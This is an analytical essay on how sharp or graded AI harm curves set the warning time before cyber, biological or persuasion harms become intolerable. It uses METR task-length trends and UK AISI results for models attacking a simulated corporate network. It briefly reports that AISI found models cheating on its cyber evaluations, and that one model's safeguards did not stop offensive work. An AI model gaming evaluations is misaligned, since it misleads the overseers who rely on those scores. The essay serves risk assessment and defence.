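# Sharp and Graded Harm Thresholds in AI-Enabled Cyberattack, Biological Weapons and Persuasion

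## What harm curves, thresholds and warning intervals are

A harm curve describes how expected harm changes as the capability of available AI systems rises. Its shape depends on the kind of harm. For example, a criminal group might use an AI system to break into a company's network, copy the customer database and demand a ransom. The system has to get into the network, obtain an administrator's password and reach the server that holds the data. If it fails at any of these steps, the group has no data to ransom, and the company may never learn of the attempt. A slightly better system that completes all three steps can copy the whole database in one night.

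The harm from an influence campaign, by contrast, grows gradually. A government that uses AI systems to turn foreign voters against an alliance will persuade only some of the people who read its messages. A slightly better system will persuade slightly more of them, so the campaign gains a few more people each year as the systems improve, and no single improvement turns a failing campaign into a successful one.

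Both cases are simplified, and later sections test them against evidence. The contrast matters because it affects how much warning defenders get. Officials who track the influence campaign can see small effects before large ones, but officials who count stolen databases may see none before a severe loss.

### Points on the curve and the time between them

A harm curve plots expected harm against capability, such as a country's yearly ransomware losses against the skill of the best model that criminals can obtain. A *sharp threshold* is a narrow range of capability within which harm goes from near zero to severe. If one model always fails at a certain kind of intrusion and its slightly more capable successor usually completes it, the sharp threshold lies between the two models. *Graded harm* rises without jumps over a wide range of capability. For example, each new model might persuade one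 more reader in a thousand.

The *detection point* is the level of harm or capability at which someone could first notice the danger, for instance when a model completes a simulated break-in in a laboratory test. The *tolerance point* is the level of harm beyond which the outcome is unacceptable. Two state laws on AI developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, put numbers on something close to the tolerance point. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), both laws treat a risk as catastrophic if it contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage.

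The *warning interval* is the time between the detection point and the tolerance point. If a test reveals a dangerous capability in January and losses become unacceptable in October, the interval is nine months. *Response time* is how long it takes to put effective safeguards in place after a warning. If a software maker needs eleven months to fix a flaw and get the fix onto its customers' machines, its response time is eleven months. A warning is usable only if the interval is longer than the response time, so a nine-month warning comes too late for that company.

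The harm curve relates harm to capability, but the warning interval is measured in time, so its length also depends on how fast AI progresses. AI can advance through a wide range of capability in a few months. Because the detection point may be a level of capability, a warning is still possible with a sharp curve if somebody can measure the capability before anyone uses it to do harm. The next section covers how much time a curve of a given steepness leaves.

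Maintenance engineers have a close equivalent to the warning interval, called the P-F interval. It is the time between the first detectable sign that a part is failing (the potential failure, P) and the failure itself (the functional failure, F). Reliabilityweb's *rcm on condition task interval determination* gives a US Naval Air Systems Command rule for failures that affect safety. The time between inspections is the P-F interval divided by the number of inspections that should fall inside it. With a twelve-month interval and three inspections, a crew checks the part every four months. The manual also allows for inspectors missing the sign, using an acceptable probability of failing to detect it. Similarly, an AI developer that waits longer than the warning interval between tests of its models may find the danger only after the tolerance point has passed.

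The nearest idea in AI policy to a warning interval is the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's appearance in the most advanced models and its wide spread. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, observes that the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly once a developer has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She wants governments to use the buffer for defences such as disease monitoring or better security at power companies. The buffer ends when the capability has spread, whereas a warning interval ends when harm becomes intolerable, so the two coincide only where wide access is what pushes harm past the tolerance point.

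Toner notes that the buffer could almost disappear if someone discovered techniques that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. Response time can also be hard to shorten. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, software makers must test each repair before they distribute it, because a bad one can break working systems, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did at airports in 2024. The article argues for restricting access to the strongest models at first to give defenders time to do this work.

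In philosophy, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a similar contrast between abrupt and gradual harm. It separates a *decisive* path to existential catastrophe, in which an advanced AI system causes one overwhelming event, from an *accumulative* path, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions over years. Existential catastrophe is a narrower subject than the harms considered here. The accumulative path ends with a triggering event and a collapse from which society cannot recover, so a slow build-up of harm can end abruptly. This possibility matters when single events add up across a society.

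### Three things called a threshold

Writers on AI safety use the word "threshold" for a feature of the world, for a line that somebody chooses, and for a limit on acceptable risk.

A sharp threshold is a level of capability at which harm jumps. Nobody chooses that level, and it may be one that nobody has thought to test.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a *capability threshold* as a predefined model capability at which additional safety measures are deemed necessary. A company might decide, for example, to restrict who may use a model once the model can complete a certain simulated intrusion.

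A *risk threshold* is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a regulator or company will accept. For example, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The rule does not mention particular parts of the aircraft, so engineers have to work out what it requires of each one.

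These thresholds need not fall in the same place. A developer can set a capability threshold where harm rises gradually, and harm can jump at a level where no developer has set one. Murray and colleagues object that AI companies' safety frameworks set limits on capability without measuring risk, which also depends on who attacks, what they attack and how. The companies have a practical reason for this, since a laboratory can test what a model does before release but cannot observe the frequency of attacks that nobody has yet tried. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability as a common proxy for risk, and adds that a risk threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. Few estimates of AI risk are nearly that precise. Koessler and colleagues see a use for both kinds of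 threshold, with risk thresholds helping developers decide where to set capability thresholds.

### Expected harm and its factors

Getting from capability to harm takes a model of how the harm comes about. Anterola and colleagues, who build on Murray and colleagues, write the expected yearly harm of each attack pathway as a product:

E[H] = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. In a hypothetical example, 200 attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success and a loss of $1 million if it succeeds, give an expected harm of $10 million a year.

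Much of that harm would occur without AI. Risk modellers use *uplift* to mean how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the tools available without it. To find the harm that AI adds, Anterola and colleagues compute the product with and without AI, take the difference, and sum the differences over all pathways. If AI doubled the attempts in the example to 400, tripled the chance of success to 15% and raised the loss per success to $1.5 million, expected harm would rise ninefold to $90 million, although no single factor more than tripled.

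AI can raise N by leading more people to try, or the same people to try more often. It can raise P by giving attackers better tools, and the harm per success by letting them take on richer or more important victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of cyberattacks, calls these changes volume uplift, efficacy uplift and target uplift. It splits N into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, which gives four factors. The study models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated total risk. No single factor drove the increase across the nine.

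The evidence behind those results is thin, as the researchers acknowledge. Nine human experts estimated the factors for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller business, and language models simulating experts estimated them for the others. Where both groups judged the same scenario, the humans expected much larger increases. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The study gives stronger support to the claim that AI can affect every factor than to any estimate of how much.

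A modeller can also assume that AI affects risk through only some of these routes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses the same three terms for attempts to synthesise a dangerous pathogen, but fixes the number of attempts per year and lets AI affect risk only through the time an attempt takes. This simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out people who would try only with an AI system's help.

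Because the factors multiply, a harm curve can be sharp in one factor and smooth in another. Anterola and colleagues collect results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed it in none of 10 attempts. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Ten attempts leave a wide margin of error (for 2 in 10, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%), and success in a simulation does not establish success against a defended company. Still, P on this test rose from about zero to a substantial level in two months. Nothing suggests that the number of criminals or the loss per successful attack also jumped in that time.

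The effect of a jump in P on total harm depends on N. Suppose P rises from zero to one half and each success causes $1 million in losses. Expected annual harm then rises by $1 million if there are two attempts a year, and by $1 billion if there are 2,000. While P stays at zero, the number of people trying can grow for years without any effect on recorded losses. Counting failed attempts would detect growth that loss data would miss.

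The harm curve refers to available systems because harm depends on access as well as skill. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model that anybody can use over the internet through its developer's interface. The factor is lower if the developer vets users, and it can be higher if anybody can download the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because users can then remove the safeguards. A company can therefore move the world some way along the curve by changing how it releases a model, without training a better one.

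Expected harm is also an average over what could happen, so it can be large even in a year when nothing does. If the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people is 1 in 100, the expected harm is 10,000 deaths a year. A hazard that kills 10,000 people every year has the same expected harm, but its deaths appear in the mortality statistics each year, while most decades would pass without an attack. Someone relying on death counts would not see the danger until an attack happened.

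### The three domains

Cyberattack covers theft, extortion, espionage and sabotage carried out through computers. It already does great damage without AI, so "near zero" in a sharp threshold refers here to the harm that AI adds. An estimate that Anterola and colleagues use puts the worldwide cost of cyberattack at about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes growing evidence of AI systems in actual attacks, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence on cyberattacks and fraud as strong.

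Biological weapons are pathogens or toxins released on purpose to cause disease. An attacker must choose an agent, obtain it, produce it and deliver it. Some of these stages mainly require knowledge, which a language model can supply, while others require materials and hands-on skill. Few attacks are on record, so the evidence comes mostly from model tests and expert judgement. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

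Persuasion and manipulation cover the use of AI systems to change what people believe or do, in politics, commerce or private life. Each person influenced is a small success in itself, and the overall effect does not depend on a final step. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover harmful manipulation, but they do not claim that it suits diffuse harms that cascade over time. For a campaign to change votes, their formula can include the number of votes changed, but it has no obvious term for a gradual loss of trust in elections.

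## How steepness sets the length of the warning

It is natural to think that a harm which begins abruptly leaves defenders no time, and that a harm which grows by degrees leaves them plenty. Both beliefs depend on more than the shape of the curve. The argument about sharp harms has three premises:

1. Harm stays near zero until AI systems reach a certain capability, and then rises steeply.
2. Nothing noticeable happens below that capability.
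3. AI progress crosses the steep part faster than anyone can build safeguards.

*Conclusion:* defenders get no usable warning.

The argument about graded harms runs in parallel:

1. Harm rises by degrees as capability grows.
2. People notice the early rise and attribute it to AI.
3. The rise is slow relative to the response time.

*Conclusion:* defenders get ample warning.

Only premise 1 of each argument is about shape. Premise 2 concerns what people can observe, and premise 3 compares the speed of AI progress with the speed of defence, so any one premise can fail while the others hold. For example, people can have a year's notice of a sharp harm if a laboratory test reveals the capability early, while a graded harm can pass the tolerance point unnoticed if nobody connects the growing losses with AI.

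### One number for steepness

A simple formula shows how much each premise contributes:

harm = c^n / (c^n + K^n)

Here c is the capability of the best available AI system. Harm is a share of its maximum, which is the harm AI would add if capability were no longer a limit. K is the capability at which harm reaches half that maximum, and the exponent n is the steepness. Pharmacologists use the same curve, the Hill equation, to relate a drug's dose to its effect.

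If the steepness n is 1, two doublings of capability, from half of K to twice K, raise harm from 33% to 67% of the maximum. If n is 10, the same two doublings raise it from 0.1% to 99.9%.

Suppose that officials first notice the harm at 1% of its maximum and that it becomes intolerable at 10%. Both percentages are illustrative. To find the capability at each point, divide the harm by what remains of the maximum (harm / (1 − harm)), which gives (c/K)^n. This ratio is 1/99 when harm is 1% and 1/9 when harm is 10%. It therefore grows elevenfold over the warning interval, and capability itself grows by a factor of 11^(1/n). In doublings of capability, that is:

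warning interval = log2(11) / n ≈ 3.46 / n

If capability doubles every four months, the interval is about 14 months for n = 1 and 1.4 months for n = 10.

Suppose that safeguards take six months to build. With n = 1, harm is at 2.8% of its maximum when they are ready, and officials have almost eight months to spare. With n = 10, harm has reached 99.7% of its maximum by then. The warning lasts six months at n = 2.3, so any steeper curve leaves too little time, even one that few people would call sudden. At n = 3, for example, a system at half of K already causes 11% of the maximum harm, yet the warning lasts only 4.6 months.

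Earlier detection helps much less when the curve is steep. To gain a six-month warning with n = 10, officials would have to notice the harm at about three millionths of its maximum. If the maximum were $100 billion a year, they would have to spot about $340,000 of AI-caused losses. Premise 2 of the sharp case is therefore often nearly true in practice even where it is strictly false, because the harm that occurs below the threshold is too small for anyone to find.

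A graded harm curve gives ample warning only if somebody is measuring the right thing, precisely enough to separate AI's share from the rest. With n = 1 and the same six-month response time, officials must notice the harm and attribute it to AI before it reaches about 3.8% of the maximum. If they notice it only at 5%, the warning shrinks from 14 months to 4.3, and safeguards arrive too late. On a maximum of $100 billion a year, 5% is $5 billion, which is too small to detect in estimates of worldwide cyberattack losses because those are uncertain by hundreds of billions.

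Capability tests change the comparison. A laboratory test might detect a model's dangerous skill when it reaches a quarter of K. With n = 10, harm at that level is about a millionth of the maximum, and nearly seven months remain before it becomes intolerable. With n = 1, harm has already reached 20% of the maximum, twice the tolerable level, because much of the harm on a gentle curve occurs at low capability. A test set near the capability where harm takes off can therefore give good warning of a sharp harm but warn of a graded harm too late. Setting such a test is difficult because testers have to estimate K before they have observed any harm to estimate it from.

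### When there is no interval

The formula treats harm as a smooth quantity, but some harms arrive as rare, very large events. Suppose the attack described earlier, which would kill a million people, would have a yearly chance of 10% if AI capability were no longer a limit. At 1% of the maximum harm, the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, and at 10% it is 1 in 100. With n = 1, capability takes 14 months to move from the first level to the second, so by the formula this is a graded harm with a long warning. But the chance of even one attack in those 14 months is only about 1 in 200, so there would almost certainly be no attack to serve as a warning, and the first one to occur would already be intolerable.

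The interval can also vanish because the best available system improves in steps, when developers release new models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete software tasks that take a human programmer about 12 hours. That was twice the estimate for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. If c stands for task length, this one release doubled capability. The stretch from 1% to 10% of maximum harm is shorter than one doubling whenever n is above about 3.5. With n = 10 it is about a third of a doubling, so if releases come one doubling apart, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that no released model lands inside it. The best available model would then go from below the detection point to above the tolerance point in a single release.

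Criminals need time to learn what a new model can do, and that delay may be the only warning left. A developer can recover some warning time by testing a model before release.

Forecasters do not reliably predict such steps. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the testing organisation METR, predicted that the longest task length would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that by early March the estimate had already risen from about 5 hours to about 12 in the two and a half months between two Anthropic models. Cotra warned against taking the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 was no better than GPT-5.2 at the bottom of that range and about eleven times better at the top, which would be enough to cross the whole interval from 1% to 10% even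 with n = 1. With measurements this imprecise, the size of a step may be unclear even after the model's release.

### How fast capability grows

The four-month doubling time comes from measurements of task length, the most widely cited general measure of AI progress, which the non-profit METR introduced. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks mostly involve software. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on it several times, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%.

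The estimated growth rate depends on the starting year and the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. Only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates.

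The table gives the warning interval, in months, for several doubling times. The two-month doubling time in the last column is hypothetical and assumes progress twice as fast as in the four-month case.

| Steepness n | 196 days | 4 months | 89 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.3 | 13.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
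| 10 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

With n = 2 and a six-month response time, the warning is long enough to use if the doubling time is 196 days or four months, but not if it is 89 days. The starting year of the trend line can therefore change which argument's conclusion applies, even when the harm, its curve and the safeguards stay the same.

Errors in the level of the time horizon affect the length of the warning less than errors in the doubling time do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and guesses. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor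 does not change the warning interval, which depends only on the ratio between two capabilities. However, a shift by a factor of 2.3 would change when any given horizon is reached by almost five months at a four-month doubling time. The re-analysis could not rule out that METR's stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

Evidence from Anthropic makes the two-month column more plausible. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the speed-up to the company's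 use of AI in its research. If growth in task length sped up by the same factor across the industry, every warning interval would roughly halve. With n = 1, the warning would last about seven months, and a six-month response would be too slow for any steepness above about 1.15.

There are several reasons to doubt that reading. The finding covers one company and includes models that Anthropic had not released, and METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's overall judgement is that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. But the acceleration matters for premise 3 of both arguments, because faster AI progress does not automatically shorten response times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors) points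 out that each faster cycle leaves less time to check that a new model is safe. AI may also speed up some defences, such as finding and repairing software flaws, but it would speed up passing a law or vaccinating a population less.

### Task length as a stand-in

Nobody is harmed by a model's time horizon. It serves here as a stand-in for dangerous capability, and the match is loose.

METR's tasks differ from most work, including criminal work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences that METR's own researchers have listed: a program can score every task, no task involves other autonomous agents, and few tasks impose tight limits on resources or punish mistakes. In a defended network, by contrast, one mistake that alerts the owner may end an intruder's whole attack. Lee adds that people in real workplaces often have to work out what the task is, and may disagree afterwards about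 whether it was done well.

METR has since tried to measure some of this. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker where the work called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a likely reason for the difference. The acceleration it found is mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones.

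Records of real work show the same unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents working on the company's research succeeded at 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but 25% of jobs writing code to serve models to users. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such records that the tasks AI can complete in real work are much shorter than those in METR's tests, and that their length is growing more slowly. It finds that the length of tasks agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew much less inside OpenAI between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

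If dangerous work resembles this messier work more than it resembles a test, the doubling time in the table is too short, and so are the warning times. This is a reason to doubt the fastest estimates, but it offers little reassurance, because OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled in seven months.

Outside software, the time a task takes people may not predict AI success at all. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) recounts that METR found little correlation between the two when it applied its method to video understanding. Another group also found little correlation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A persuasive message may take a person ten minutes to write, but that time has no obvious connection with the message's effect on a reader. Growing a virus may take an expert weeks, mostly spent waiting for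 cells.

The choice of a 50% success rate is arbitrary for harm as well. A criminal who can send 10,000 attempts at no cost profits from a model that succeeds once in a thousand, while someone with a single chance to carry out an attack needs a model that hardly ever fails. As a model's success rate rises, it becomes useful to the first attacker long before the second.

### Capability has no natural unit

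The deeper weakness is that the formula's steepness n, which describes how harm changes with c, depends on the measure chosen for c. Any measure that puts AI systems in the right order can serve as c.

If we measure capability as c^10 instead of c, the curve with n = 10 becomes a curve with an exponent of 1. The systems keep the same ranking, but the sharp harm is now graded, even though nothing in the world has changed. The reverse transformation makes any gentle curve look steep. Defining a sharp threshold as a "narrow range of capability" has the same problem, because a range that is narrow on one scale can be wide on another.

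Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that this problem affects every existing measure of AI capability. Measuring the size of an improvement requires a scale on which each unit always stands for the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Tests of AI do little more than rank models. A model that scores 60% on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one that scores 40%, but it isn't necessarily 50% better.

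Lewis argues that the objection also applies to time horizons, because although hours are a proper unit, an hour of task length need not be a fixed amount of capability. METR's figures put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's at 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions would exceed all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the step is similar in size to many others. Lewis suspects that task length grows exponentially partly because people take exponentially longer as tasks get harder for them, and that the growth is therefore less informative about AI than the chart suggests.

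Even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in task length do not add equal difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because a small gain in ability greatly extends the horizon among shorter tasks, a harm that depends on ability would rise slowly there when plotted against task length, and more abruptly among longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason to expect the pattern to hold for tasks longer than those in the current collection.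 Serious attacks are more likely to be long tasks than short ones.

Rescaling capability does not change the warning interval, because the interval is a length of time. When capability doubles every four months, the rescaled measure c^10 doubles every 12 days. The interval on the new scale is 3.46 doublings of 12 days each, or 1.4 months, as before. Two analysts who measure capability differently will report different values of n and different doubling times. If each uses one scale throughout, they will still agree on the ratio of the doubling time to n, which is all the warning depends on. Taking the two values from different scales, for instance by combining METR's doubling time with an n estimated from examination scores, is an error. The 14 months and 1.4 months above are meaningful only if 1 and 10 are the steepness of harm against task length, and both values are assumptions.

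Officials can sometimes estimate the warning time without measuring capability. While harm is still small, the doubling time divided by n is roughly the time in which harm itself doubles. Suppose that losses from AI-assisted fraud in some country are $10 million in one quarter, $20 million in the next and $40 million in the one after that. If $500 million a quarter is intolerable and the trend continues, the country has about 11 months before losses reach that level. For cybersecurity, Lewis similarly recommends looking at incidents and insurance premiums before any general index of AI capability.

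The method needs early losses that people can see and attribute to AI. If an intrusion has never succeeded, or nobody has managed to make a pathogen, the recorded harm is zero and has no doubling time from which to estimate a date. Defenders then have to measure the attacker's progress through the steps that come before success.

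## Cyberattack: intrusions that succeed only if every step succeeds

Software contains many flaws, but to use one, an attacker needs an exploit, a piece of code or data that turns the flaw into control over the computer. If one detail of the exploit is wrong, the target program usually crashes or keeps running as before, and the attacker has no more access than before the attempt.

An intrusion like the ransom attack described earlier needs a series of such successes, and each stage depends on the one before it. An *all-steps chain* is a task that succeeds only if every step succeeds.

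### What 32 steps do to a success rate

Suppose that an AI system completes each step with the same probability p, and that the outcome of one step has no effect on the chances at the next. It then completes a chain of 32 steps with probability p^32:

| Success at each step | Success over 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 73% |

Raising the success rate at each step by nine percentage points, from 90% to 99%, can turn a system that nearly always fails at a many-step intrusion into one that usually succeeds, which looks like a sharp threshold. The improvement looks larger when measured in errors, because a system at 99% makes only a tenth as many as one at 90%.

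The chain's success rate rises from 1% to 10% when the error rate per step roughly halves, from 13.4% to 6.9%. A chain of 100 steps also needs roughly a halving, from 4.5% to 2.3%. A longer chain therefore delays the rise but does not make it any faster once it starts. If harm follows the success rate and errors halve every four months, the warning interval from 1% to 10% lasts about four months for either chain. A steepness of about 3.5 gives the same interval when capability doubles every four months.

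Real intruders can often retry. If a system succeeds on 90% of its tries and gets two independent tries at every step, it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, which raises its chance of completing the whole chain from 3% to 73%. Intruders can also choose between routes. Anterola and colleagues treat getting into a network as a step with alternatives, such as deceiving an employee or exploiting a flaw. If one route works 30% of the time and the other 20%, an intruder who tries both gets in 44% of the time. A well-defended network removes much of this advantage, since a failed try may alert the owner.

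An attack that needs every step to succeed cannot succeed more often than its weakest step. Anterola and colleagues illustrate this with estimates for ransomware attacks, which give an overall success rate of about 8%. Varying the success rates of just two steps, moving between machines and getting the data out, gives overall rates from about 5% to 12%.

### The simulated corporate network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built the simulated corporate network mentioned earlier to measure how far models get along such a chain. This practice network, or range, is called The Last Ones and has about 20 computers on four subnetworks. The attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around to full control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the attack.

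The model starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the break-in itself. The model then works until it finishes or runs out of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The usual limit is 100 million tokens. At that length a run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 costs roughly $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

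| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions | Predicted completion rate if steps were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 11 | 0 of 5 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 22 | 2 or 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
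| Strongest US models tested by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 80% |

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps on a budget of 10 million tokens. Average progress then rose for more than a year, but no model completed the range until Mythos Preview did in April 2026.

Sources disagree about the two April models because they describe different runs. AISI's April evaluation of Mythos Preview reported 3 completions in 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 in 10 for a later version of the same model. Anterola and colleagues list the 6 completions beside the average of 22 steps, but that average belongs to the April version. For GPT-5.5, they use the 2 in 10 from OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the model, whereas AISI reported 3 in 10 in May.

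With only ten attempts each, even a rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. But the newer checkpoint probably was stronger, because it also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. That range simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and no model had finished it before.

The zero completions recorded for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are also weak evidence that these models could not finish the range. Anterola and colleagues count 15 failed attempts for Opus 4.5, but AISI ran only five of them to the full 100 million tokens and stopped the rest at 10 million. No model has finished the range on fewer than 30 million tokens, so the shorter runs could not have shown a completion. Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its full attempts, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 31%. Some of the jump in April may therefore come from having too few earlier attempts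 to detect a low success rate.

The last column of the table estimates how often a system would finish if every step were equally likely to succeed. It assumes that each run ends at its first failed step and uses the success rate per step that would produce the observed average, which is about 95% for Opus 4.6. Over the first five rows, this method predicts about 14 completions in 45 attempts, but the models managed 6 or 7, so late steps are probably harder than early ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether such a model lacks the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

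Results on this network could overstate how well a model would do on a real one. The network was built with a path through it, nobody defends it, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and cheating that testers miss can inflate scores.

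### Later models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test of the model by the British institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Four closed models had already finished The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 finished it once. It averaged 17 steps, only one more than Opus 4.6, which never finished. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work during the tests.

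The closest evidence for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, comes from Irregular, a security firm that tested the model together with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success on single skills rose modestly, from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws. On multi-stage scenarios, which a model has to complete from start to finish, it rose from 27% to 59%. A larger gain on multi-stage scenarios is expected if every step must succeed, but the two sets of tasks differ too much for the comparison to prove that this is the cause.

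The two models scored almost the same on evading detection, at 51% and 52%. The Last Ones does not test this skill, which an attacker would need on a defended network. Irregular also gave both models 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category, and Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The models have thus succeeded in practice networks before succeeding against the best-defended systems, and the skills needed against those systems are improving unevenly.

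### Is the jump a product of the scoring?

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many sudden jumps in language models' abilities came from how researchers scored the models. Suppose a test of sums with five-digit answers gives credit only when every digit is correct. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time scores 59%. The ability to add seems to appear suddenly, although accuracy per digit may have risen steadily through the models in between. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, such jumps became gradual improvements.

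The same objection applies to The Last Ones. Completions rose from zero to 3 in 10 within two months, while the average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22. The average is a *partial-progress measure*, which counts completed steps instead of only whole tasks. Anyone who looked only at completions would have thought that Mythos Preview's capability had appeared suddenly.

But the objection concerns ability, and a harm curve shows damage. A pupil who gets four digits out of five right has learned most of the arithmetic, while an intruder who stops at step 31 has not stolen the company's database. When theft or sabotage depends on the last step, the all-or-nothing score is closer to the harm, so it indicates how much damage a model could do now. The partial score is closer to the underlying ability, so it gives some idea of how soon a later model could do that damage.

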